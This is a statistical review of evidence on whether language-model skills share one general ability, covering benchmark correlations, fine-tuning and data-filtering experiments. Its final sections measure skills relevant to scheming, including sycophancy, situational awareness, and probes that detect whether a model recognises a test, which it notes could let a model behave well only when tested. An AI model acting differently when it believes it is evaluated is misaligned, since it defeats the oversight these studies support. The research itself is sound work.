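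The method first breaks down the scores for each base into three influences that are as independent of each other as possible. This step only works if the influences are not normally distributed, because otherwise many breakdowns would fit equally well. The method then tries every ordering of the influences and keeps the solution in which all the bases share one set of capabilities and the influences stay closest to independent. An inexactness score measures the remaining dependence and is zero for a perfect fit.

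The best solution runs from general problem-solving, through instruction following, to mathematics. General problem-solving corresponds most closely to BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, instruction following to IFEval, and mathematics to MATH. For Llama-3-8B, the equation for instruction following is

*z*₂ = 2.76*z*₁ + 24*ε*₂

Here *z*₁ is general problem-solving, which has a standard deviation of 5.69 among these models, and *ε*₂ is an independent influence with a standard deviation of 1. General problem-solving contributes a standard deviation of 15.7 (2.76 × 5.69) to instruction following and the independent influence contributes 24, so general problem-solving accounts for 30% of the variance. The same calculation gives 14% for Llama-3.1-8B, 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and 29% for Qwen2.5-14B. If the model is right, most of the variation in instruction following among versions of the same base does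 not come from general problem-solving.

This is consistent with a regression on officially released models that included both pretraining compute and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was associated with a gain of about 13 points on IFEval and a loss of about 4 on MMLU-Pro. Together, the two inputs explained about 60% of the variation in MMLU-Pro but only 36% in IFEval. The two skills can therefore improve together over the years, since newer models get more of both inputs, but move in opposite directions when only fine-tuning varies.

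The causal order is much less certain. The method assumes that every pair of capabilities has a causal relation, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that two capabilities might be correlated without either affecting the other. They also chose the base models partly by fit. Five of the eight most common bases had similar patterns of scores, and they dropped Qwen2-7B from those five because the other four gave a lower inexactness score (0.04).

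Adding two smaller bases, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, changed the first capability from general problem-solving to a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained, though for Llama-3-8B its strength fell from 0.27 to 0.12. Removing the models that fine-tuning had made worse raised the inexactness score to 0.13. It also changed the estimated effect of general problem-solving on instruction following for Qwen2.5-14B from 1.70 to −0.18, so the original estimate depended heavily on those models.

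Jin and colleagues also tested the link to mathematics directly, by fine-tuning four base models on IFEval. The scores before and after, in per cent, were:

| Base model | IFEval | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 46 → 49 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 54 → 55 | 44 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 61 → 63 | 53 → 52 |
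| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 53 → 52 | 41 → 40 |

They describe the improvement in mathematics as substantial, but only the two Qwen models improved, by at most five points. Given the effect strengths in their causal graphs, the IFEval gains should have raised MATH scores by at least nine points for each of the first three models. Standard instruction-tuned versions of the Qwen models improved much more on MATH, but their training differed in many other ways. The test gives clearer evidence about general problem-solving, since IFEval scores rose by 17 to 47 points while BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro scores moved by three points at most. However, training on IFEval itself may have taught the models to follow that benchmark's kinds of instruction rather than instructions in general.

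### Why a low correlation within a group is weak evidence

If a skill correlates with the index at 0.8 across years but at 0.4 within a generation, the skill may be largely separate from general capability, or the correlation may have dropped only because models of one generation differ less on the index. Even if the same line relates the skill to the index in every generation, with the same scatter around it, that scatter makes up a larger share of the variation in the skill when the index varies less.

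Psychologists have a correction for this restricted range. Let *r* be the correlation within the generation, and *u* the standard deviation of the index in the full sample divided by its standard deviation within the generation. The correlation in the full sample should then be

*R* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the index has a standard deviation of 15 points across all years and 5 within a generation, *u* is 3. A correlation of 0.43 within the generation, Krakauer's average for the latest period, then becomes 1.29 / 1.57, or 0.82, in the full sample, so the two correlations could describe the same relation.

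The correction can't show that they do, because it assumes that one straight line, with the same scatter around it, holds both within and between generations. Comparing the slopes, meaning the difference in skill that goes with each extra index point, tests part of this assumption. Selecting models by their index values lowers the correlation but doesn't change the expected slope. If the slope is the same within generations as between them, the lower correlation isn't evidence that the skill and the index are separate. If the slope is much flatter within generations, something other than the index probably raised the skill over the years, unless noise in the index explains the difference.

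Noise matters more within a generation because the real differences between models are smaller. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences. Random error lowers an observed correlation to

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A score of 50% on a 280-question test has a standard error of about 3 points. If the real differences between models have a standard deviation of 15 points, the test's reliability is 225 / 234, or 0.96. If they have a standard deviation of 4 points, it is 16 / 25, or 0.64. With two such tests and a true correlation of 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.77 in the sample with the 15-point spread and 0.51 in the one with the 4-point spread. Restricted range would also lower the true correlation, so the full drop would be larger. Noise in the index also flattens the slope,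 so researchers should estimate that noise before comparing slopes.

Ceiling effects make both problems worse. Krakauer's fitted curve for the best MMLU scores levels off at 94%, which leaves recent models only a few points apart. A low correlation between MMLU and a harder test among those models may mean only that MMLU no longer separates them.

Near-duplicates can have a similar effect. If a group consists of compressed copies of one model, or runs of it at almost the same settings, the scores within the group differ mostly by chance. Subtracting the group's average then leaves mostly noise, so the correlation will be near zero however the skills are related. Hardy and colleagues warn that near-duplicates also bias results towards the families with the most entries.

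Selection can even make a positive correlation negative. Suppose a developer trains many candidate models whose skills in mathematics and writing correlate at 0.5, and releases only the better half by average score. Any released model weak at mathematics must be good at writing, or its average would have been too low. If the skills are normally distributed, the correlation among the released models is only 0.04, and it falls to −0.33 if the developer releases only the best tenth. Outsiders who see only released models might conclude that the skills trade off against each other, even though they are positively correlated among all the candidates.

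Selection also affects comparisons of fine-tuned models. Jin and colleagues point out that if researchers prefer Qwen models for mathematics projects because those models respond well to fine-tuning on mathematics, comparisons between bases will confound the effect of fine-tuning with the choice of which model to fine-tune.

These effects can explain a recent finding about the best models on leaderboards. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) analyzed 295 models on 12 benchmarks, then repeated the analysis on the top half by average score. In the full sample, the five largest components accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the median benchmark and 79.5% in the worst-fitting one. In the top half, these figures fell to 87.6% and 71.0%. The effective number of dimensions rose from 2.11 to 4.80. This measure is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variation and 12 if all twelve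 contribute equally. Wang interprets these results to mean that one general factor dominates across the full range from small to large models, and that other dimensions become visible among the strongest.

Selecting the best models would by itself produce nearly the same result. Suppose all 12 benchmarks correlate with each other at about 0.65, which gives the full sample's effective dimension of 2.11, and the scores are normally distributed. Keeping the top half by average score reduces the variance of the average to 36% but leaves the differences between benchmarks unchanged. The correlations fall to 0.39 and the effective dimension rises to 4.5, close to Wang's 4.80. For two other benchmark sets that Wang analysed, the same calculation predicts 3.5 and 5.2, while the actual values were 2.86 and 4.74. The weaker fit among the best models is therefore no evidence that their skills depend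 less on a general ability than weaker models' skills do.

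## Experiments that change one input

Comparisons among existing models depend on the inputs developers chose, and developers tend to increase several at once. In an experiment, researchers change one input, keep the others fixed and see which scores change. Any difference beyond chance variation between training runs must then come from that input.

The single-ability explanation predicts how far the other skills should move. If every skill depends only on general ability *G*, with a weight *λⱼ* for skill *j*, then

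change in skill *j* = *λⱼ* × change in *G*

The weights stay the same whatever changes *G*. Suppose programming scores have usually risen by one point for every three points on a hacking test. If an experiment lowers hacking by nine points by lowering general ability, programming should fall by three. If programming doesn't fall, the input affects hacking without changing general ability. But that wouldn't show how much of the usual correlation is due to general ability, since other inputs, such as compute, may affect hacking differently from the one the researchers changed.

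### Uneven preparation for tests

Models differ greatly in how much training they get on the kinds of task that benchmarks use. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from leakage, in which a model is trained on the test questions themselves. Some developers mix question-and-answer examples into the pretraining text. Others, including the developers of Gemma and Llama 3, choose their mixture of text partly by how well trial models do on benchmarks. Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared base models from before and after November 2023.

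They fitted the following equation to the scores of 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters:

score = *r* + *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is pretraining compute, and *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. *N* is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. For each benchmark, the researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. After this training, the lead was half a percentage point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant.

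Scores still rose with compute after the fine-tuning, and more regularly than before, so the fine-tuning did not simply make all models alike. The equation accounted for 94% of the variation in MMLU scores before the fine-tuning and 99% after, and for 90% of the variation in GSM8K scores before and 96% after.

In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave copies of the older models one round of the same fine-tuning. The copies led the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead over the older ones. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed this lead too. Since the researchers chose which models to prepare, the experiment shows that preparation can produce a gap of the observed size. It is still an inference that preparation caused the gap between older and newer models, but the two experiments together support it well.

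Much of what the newer models had learned seems to concern the format of the questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, which are normally scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers instead listed the answers as options to choose from, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU.

Test preparation can distort the correlations between tests in either direction. If newer models have been prepared more for every test, preparation is another shared input and raises the correlations. If one developer prepares its models for mathematics tests and another for reading tests, preparation lowers them.

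### Identical fine-tuning before every test

Researchers can find out which effect is larger by preparing all models equally and seeing whether the correlations rise or fall. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 models from six families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Their 24 benchmarks cover language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training questions. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a validation set. They then scored each of the resulting 1,464 models on its benchmark's test questions.

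The benchmarks' rankings of the models were compared using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.52 means two benchmarks agree on 76% of pairs, and a tau of 0.76 means they agree on 88%.

| | Models as released | After identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
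| Average tau between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| First component's share of variation | 70% | 86% |
| First five components' share of variation | 91% | 97% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For normally distributed scores, τ corresponds to an ordinary correlation of sin(πτ/2), so the two average τ values are equivalent to correlations of about 0.73 and 0.93.

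Equal preparation raised the original correlations, so uneven preparation had been hiding the common dimension in these models more than creating it. If the correlations had come mainly from some models being better prepared for every test, equal preparation would have lowered them. Unequal practice across tests apparently lowered the correlations more than newer models' greater overall practice raised them.

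Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that fine-tuning uncovered the agreement rather than creating it. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, on documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen in pretraining. For base models, the ranking by perplexity before any fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78, so the models must have differed in this way before the experiment. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, which Zhang and colleagues expected, because instruction tuning raises benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

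Part of the increase may come from more reliable scores. A model unfamiliar with a test's task scores close to chance, and its rank among other such models is mostly luck. Fine-tuning raises its score into a range where the test can measure differences between models. The choice of benchmarks may also have contributed to the increase. Zhang and colleagues excluded six on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. Excluding them was sensible, but it favours benchmarks on which the method works.

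Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single hidden factor dominates what models can achieve after preparation, and suggest that the smaller components in ordinary scores may reflect exposure to particular tasks. If so, a pattern such as "Claudiness" would partly reflect what each developer trained for. But equal preparation could also produce a nearly one-dimensional table in the contingent world, because it removes much of the variation that comes from developers working on each skill separately. The result is therefore weak evidence against separate abilities in models as companies release them.

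The result also leaves compute as a possible common cause. The first component rises with pretraining compute among models whose amount of training text is public. Within the Qwen family, the first component accounts for 93% of the variation after fine-tuning. These 26 models come from one developer and range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so size is probably their largest difference. Twenty-four separate abilities could produce the same percentage if each followed size closely.

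The earlier experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggests how closely scores can follow compute. After equal preparation, their equation accounted for 98.9% of the variation in MMLU scores and 95.8% in GSM8K scores, with almost no contribution from the date. Two scores that follow the same compute curve this closely will correlate at about 0.97, whether compute improves one ability or two. Equal preparation therefore makes the data cleaner, but the data still fit both world B and world C.

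The same may not hold for the strongest models. Most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice, and none involves long tasks with software tools. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used reinforcement learning to avoid needing a training set. They first trained a model on a single question with a known answer. Then they trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding the model's most common answer across repeated attempts. Supervised fine-tuning was much less stable in their tests, and its effect on the MATH500 benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the training data.

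Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. These versions had a reported average lead of 27 points over the original, which almost vanished after all the models received the same preparation. Wang and Heckel infer that the earlier training had mostly taught familiarity with the tasks rather than better reasoning. But the preparation was reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, which is also mathematics training, so the original model may have learned during the experiment what the other versions had learned before it. One group of models, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, kept an advantage.

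### Removing the training data for one skill

Equal preparation makes models' specialised training more alike, but data filtering tests the causal graphs more directly because it creates a single difference between otherwise similar models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

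The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 specialist biology documents. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the documents in a shorter final training stage. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which let harmless ones back in. All the models had the same architecture and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To reach that total, the filtered models were trained on a little of their text more than once.

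The target test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it scored 50% on the public version, compared with 25% for guessing. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the model's score is weak evidence of knowledge. They therefore used two stricter versions. The first has 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. In the second, with 1,076 questions, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers check which answer it gives the highest probability.

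The filtered models scored no better than guessing on the second version, but lost only part of the unfiltered model's performance on the first. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of physical common sense, everyday situations and understanding long passages, or on 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, all but the four closest to the filtered material. If the filter had worked by lowering general ability, scores on these tests would also have fallen sharply. The training data therefore affects knowledge of this subject separately from general ability.

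A model can also know something and fail to show it, so O'Brien and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could bring out the missing knowledge in the filtered models. Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the specialist text, over 10,000 steps, recovered much less in these models than in models whose developers had suppressed the same knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression but had no effect on the filtered models, which had probably never learned most of the material.

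The filtered models mainly lacked facts. In another test, the researchers asked 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract first. They could still work out an answer from a technical passage, which is closer to what people mean by general ability.

This distinction limits what the experiment shows about other skills. Facts about viruses appear in a small share of documents, which a filter can identify by their vocabulary. The training material relevant to a test of what each character in a story knows would include most novels, many news reports and a great deal of ordinary conversation. A filter could hardly remove all of it without removing much of the text from which a model learns everything else. A larger model might also infer missing facts from related subjects, and an experiment at 6.9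 billion parameters can't rule that out.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has made a similar comparison in a far larger model. According to the Kimi blog, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to exploit software flaws rising steadily as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the public version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

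Moonshot tested how filtering affected the model's ability to exploit real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%. The two newer versions were made the same way except for the filtering, according to *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026).

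The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of them, or 17% of the gain. The loss is 27% of the gain on the S-shaped scale that the ECI uses, which gives more weight to points near the top of a test because they are harder to gain. By either measure, most of the improvement in hacking remained after filtering. Moonshot's explanation, according to Antipov, is that better programming, debugging and work on long tasks improve hacking even when nobody trains for it.

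That explanation is plausible, and it counts against treating hacking as a fully separate skill, but it doesn't show that hacking depends on the same ability as writing or medicine. Finding an exploitable flaw is very similar to finding an ordinary bug, so the carry-over could come from an ability that only programming tasks share. The model also began with some knowledge of security. NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3 was already better at developing exploits than the strongest open-weight model of June 2026. Moonshot filtered the later stages of training, but K3 still had whatever it had learned in its original pretraining.

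The test also depends on whether general skills stayed the same. Moonshot says it preserved the model's general coding skills, and the released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This score shows that the filtered model is strong, but not how it compares with the unfiltered one.

Even a direct comparison would need to be very precise. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro 61.2%, a gain of 5.25 points, while the hacking score rose by 47.7 points. If one ability accounted for both gains, a loss of 9.5 points on hacking should come with a loss of about 1 point on coding, or about 2 on the S-shaped scale. A test with 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points at this level, so a general loss of that size could go unnoticed. *Deep Ignorance* is more informative because its filter reduced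 the target score to chance, which makes the predicted loss elsewhere much larger.

Moonshot's figures come from its own test of a single pair of versions. Repeating reinforcement learning with the same data can give different results, so without repeated runs outsiders can't tell how much of the 9.5 points is chance. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of the released version by 4 November 2026, but outsiders would also need the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison.

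### Training one skill by reinforcement learning

Researchers can also add training for one skill and see whether other skills improve. They usually do this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

In most of these experiments, the gains carry over to similar tasks and shrink as the tasks become less similar. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics improved performance on four other sets of mathematics problems, from easy to hard. Models improved only slightly at programming and questions across the sciences, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A change in a single ability with positive weights on every skill can't raise one skill and lower another, so at least part of the training's effect must occur some other way.

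*Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports more transfer between mathematics and programming, in both directions, but none from either to reasoning that relies heavily on knowledge. The two studies had different results for programming, perhaps because they used different models, training methods and tests. Both found that training on mathematics does little for skills very different from it.

The amount of transfer also depends on which skill is tested. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on one of six domains at a time and tested them on all six. Mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training came from another domain, while logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when it came from the same domain. The researchers attribute this difference to pretraining text, which contains a lot of mathematics, code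 and science, and to reinforcement learning drawing out what a model already knows. If so, transfer depends partly on an earlier input, the pretraining text, and isn't a pure measure of how closely two skills are connected.

*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports contrary evidence. Models trained only on games improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a group of cognitive tasks, but made little progress on the games. The researchers suggest that models learn from games to work within several constraints at once. This could be right, but it is odd for a skill to improve algebra so much and games so little. The models may instead have learned something simpler, such as finishing a chain of reasoning and giving an answer in the required form.

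The same doubt applies to a result in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), which describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%, although the training included neither examples from that benchmark nor its answer format. Imitating worked examples had already raised the score to 55%, so reinforcement learning added only the last ten points. Wang and Heckel's experiments suggest that a base model with a very low starting score may simply be unfamiliar with the task.

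Habits of this kind may themselves cause correlations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), a model that learned to use code while solving mathematics problems also improved in physics, biology, business and philosophy. The researchers attribute this to patterns of tool use that don't depend on knowledge of the subject. A habit that helps with many tasks, but not all, is much like one of the shared dice in Thomson's counterexample.

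Results for larger models are mixed too. *ROSS* (2026) took 35-billion-parameter models that had already gone through reinforcement learning and trained them further on selected parts of their own earlier attempts. Training on mathematics attempts raised every measured score outside mathematics. Training on programming attempts raised the average on three mathematics contests only from 74.2 to 75.0, and one of the three scores fell. The method is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning, so these results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The difference matters because, according to *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), imitation on mathematics alone damages other skills more than reinforcement learning does, while the gains from reinforcement learning outside mathematics stay small.

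Leading companies train on many domains together. Moonshot describes joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains for K3.1 Pro and reports consistent gains in every one. Because the model was trained on each domain, the gains would appear together even if training on one domain did not improve performance on the others. To measure that effect, a company would have to leave one domain out of a run of this size and compare the result with the full run.

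Moonshot's removal of security tasks comes close to that experiment, and most of the gain survived. This may be because transfer grows with the scale and variety of training, in which case the small single-domain experiments underestimate it, or because hacking closely resembles the coding tasks that Moonshot kept. Removing a domain that does not closely resemble any other in the training mix would help distinguish these explanations.

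## What has been measured for skills relevant to scheming

Most published evidence on the skills that scheming requires comes from comparing existing models, often of very different sizes, rather than from experiments. In these comparisons, scores on knowledge tests correlate strongly with general capability. Among open models, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested correlates only weakly with its size, and on some measures not at all. How often a model cheats seems to depend more on its developer and its instructions than on its capability.

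### Safety benchmarks and a capability score

In *Safetywashing*, the best-known study of this kind, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety really measure general capability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A model's capability score is its value on the first principal component of the rescaled scores. This component accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among 27 base models. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They also correlated the safety scores with training compute, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the chat models.

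| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
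| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so several safety benchmarks followed the capability score at least as closely as the capability benchmarks followed one another. A strongly negative correlation is just as close a relation. Models score higher on WMDP when they don't know the answers, so its correlation of −0.88 with the capability score means that dangerous knowledge rises with capability about as reliably as knowledge of ethics does.

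Ren and colleagues conclude that a benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability probably measures capability and not a distinct safety property. The data don't support this conclusion, because the correlations pool models ranging from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. Across that range, a separate property that improves with compute would correlate just as highly with capability.

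A rough recalculation shows how little such a sample can settle. Capability scores correlated with compute at 0.965 among the base models, and Ren and colleagues describe the relation among chat models as similarly strong. If the value is the same for chat models, controlling for compute lowers the correlation between ETHICS and capability from 0.82 to 0.23, and between TruthfulQA and capability from 0.81 to 0.07. With about 21 models, neither remaining correlation differs clearly from zero. The drop isn't evidence that the benchmarks measure properties separate from capability either, since compute would also raise a general ability.

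Their own results on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show that a benchmark can correlate almost perfectly with capability and still contain a separate property. They scored the same models on MMLU in two ways. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, correlated with accuracy at 0.96. A direct measure of calibration error correlated with accuracy at only 0.20. The Brier score adds two terms together:

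Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The first term is calibration error, and the second depends only on how often the model is right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but always gives 100% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. The first model's Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and the second's is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score even though only the other one is calibrated.

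The practical warning in *Safetywashing* doesn't depend on the cause of the correlations. If larger models score higher on a safety benchmark, a company can report a better safety score just by training a larger model. A pooled correlation is enough to support that warning, but it doesn't show that work on the property the benchmark measures would be wasted, or that the property couldn't improve in a model of fixed size.

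### Honesty and scale

TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test measure different things, which is why their results seem to conflict on whether larger models are more honest. A statement is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, so a model can do better by learning more facts. The sycophancy test measures how often a model gives the answer the user appears to want.

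Among 2024 models, those with higher capability scores answered factual questions more accurately and were more likely to agree with users. Chat training alone is unlikely to explain the increase in agreement, because Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation among base models (−0.66). But the only evidence that sycophancy grows with capability is a pooled correlation, and sycophancy has the same correlation with compute. The cause could be something else the larger models of that period shared, such as their training text, and the result may not hold for later models trained against sycophancy.

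Neither test measures honesty directly. To measure it, a researcher would first have to establish what a model believes, for instance by asking a neutral question several times, and then check whether it asserts something else under pressure. A model that repeats a misconception because it knows no better is wrong but not dishonest. A test that doesn't separate error from dishonesty will tend to show honesty rising with scale, because larger models know more.

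### Knowledge of a model's own situation

A model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances is closer to what scheming requires. Researchers often measure it with the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts some of SAD's tasks and adds others. It covers 15 functions in four dimensions: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. In one task, models judge whether a text comes from a test or from ordinary use. Another task resembles the invented test of tracking what characters know, with questions about where one person thinks a second person thinks a third believes an object to be.

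The 18 models date from 2023 (GPT-4 Turbo) to 2025 (GPT-5). Their overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1, and larger and more advanced models generally did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (64.2) and GPT-5 Thinking (63.6), the newest of the three. Li and colleagues conclude that awareness is a distinct capability, because progress in reasoning or language modelling doesn't always improve it.

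One of their arguments is that models differ more within each dimension than overall. The standard deviation across models was between 6.8 and 9.6 points for the four dimensions and 6.5 for the overall score. But the overall score is the average of the four, and averaging reduces the spread unless the dimensions correlate perfectly. If the dimensions were unrelated, the overall standard deviation would be about 4. The actual 6.5 implies an average correlation between dimensions of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the standard deviations of the middle two dimensions. The upper end of that range is about the same as the average correlation between ordinary capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing*.

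The four dimensions therefore rise together fairly closely in a sample that pools two years of releases and models of very different sizes. Because the models vary so much in release date and size, this doesn't establish that the dimensions form one ability. The imperfect correlation between awareness and general measures doesn't establish that awareness is separate either, since noise in the tests would also weaken the correlation.

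Scores on some of the tasks also depend on general capability by design. To test whether models know the limits of their knowledge, Li and colleagues ask difficult science questions and then ask each model whether it knows how to solve them. A model earns credit when it answers correctly and says yes, or answers wrongly and says no. A model that always says yes will therefore score 90% if it answers 90% of the questions correctly, and 30% if it answers 30% correctly, without any knowledge of its limits. As with the Brier score, part of any correlation with capability comes from the scoring rule.

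### Recognising a test

Researchers have studied one part of situational awareness in more detail, which is whether a model can distinguish a test from real use. A model that can do this could behave well only during tests. Researchers usually measure this ability with a linear probe. They take pairs of prompts, one typical of testing and the other of real use, and record the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. At each layer, they subtract the average activations for one kind of prompt from the average for the other. The difference is a direction, and a new prompt's score is its position along that direction.

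AUROC is the standard measure of how well such scores separate the two kinds of prompt. It is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied probes to models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on 400 SAD questions. They report that the evaluation-awareness signal grows with size according to a power law, which they say makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. That claim rests entirely on a weak pooled correlation with size. They report 15 models from four families but name only ten, including two Llama models and one GPT-OSS model. They excluded the Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size,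 because they suspected that these models had seen benchmark questions in training. They also used each model's best layer, chosen on the same questions that produced the final score, which gives larger models more chances at a high score because they have more layers.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared more model sizes within each family and found no such law. It tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. All were released between June and September 2024, so release date can hardly matter. Among the Qwen models, the best probe's AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and ended at 0.73 at 32 billion. Among the Gemma models, it fell steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.59. Manek also checked whether the models could complete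 the test questions from memory and whether the questions were unusually predictable to them. Neither check suggested that the Qwen models had memorised the questions.

Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. The smallest Gemma model answered correctly 77% of the time and the largest 51%, which is close to guessing. Across the 11 models, those with better probe results did not tend to answer more accurately (rank correlation −0.26, recalculated from Manek's published scores).

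*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covered more models, with 37 configurations from seven families, released between mid-2024 and spring 2025. Its probe results allow a similar recalculation. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and parameter count.

| Models | Measure | Rank correlation with size (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|
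| Manek, all 11 | Best probe | −0.52 |
| Manek, all 11 | Direct answers | 0.24 |
| Manek, six Qwen 2.5 models | Best probe | −0.09 |
| Manek, six Qwen 2.5 models | Direct answers | 0.60 |
| Nayan and colleagues, 36 configurations | Best probe | 0.00 |

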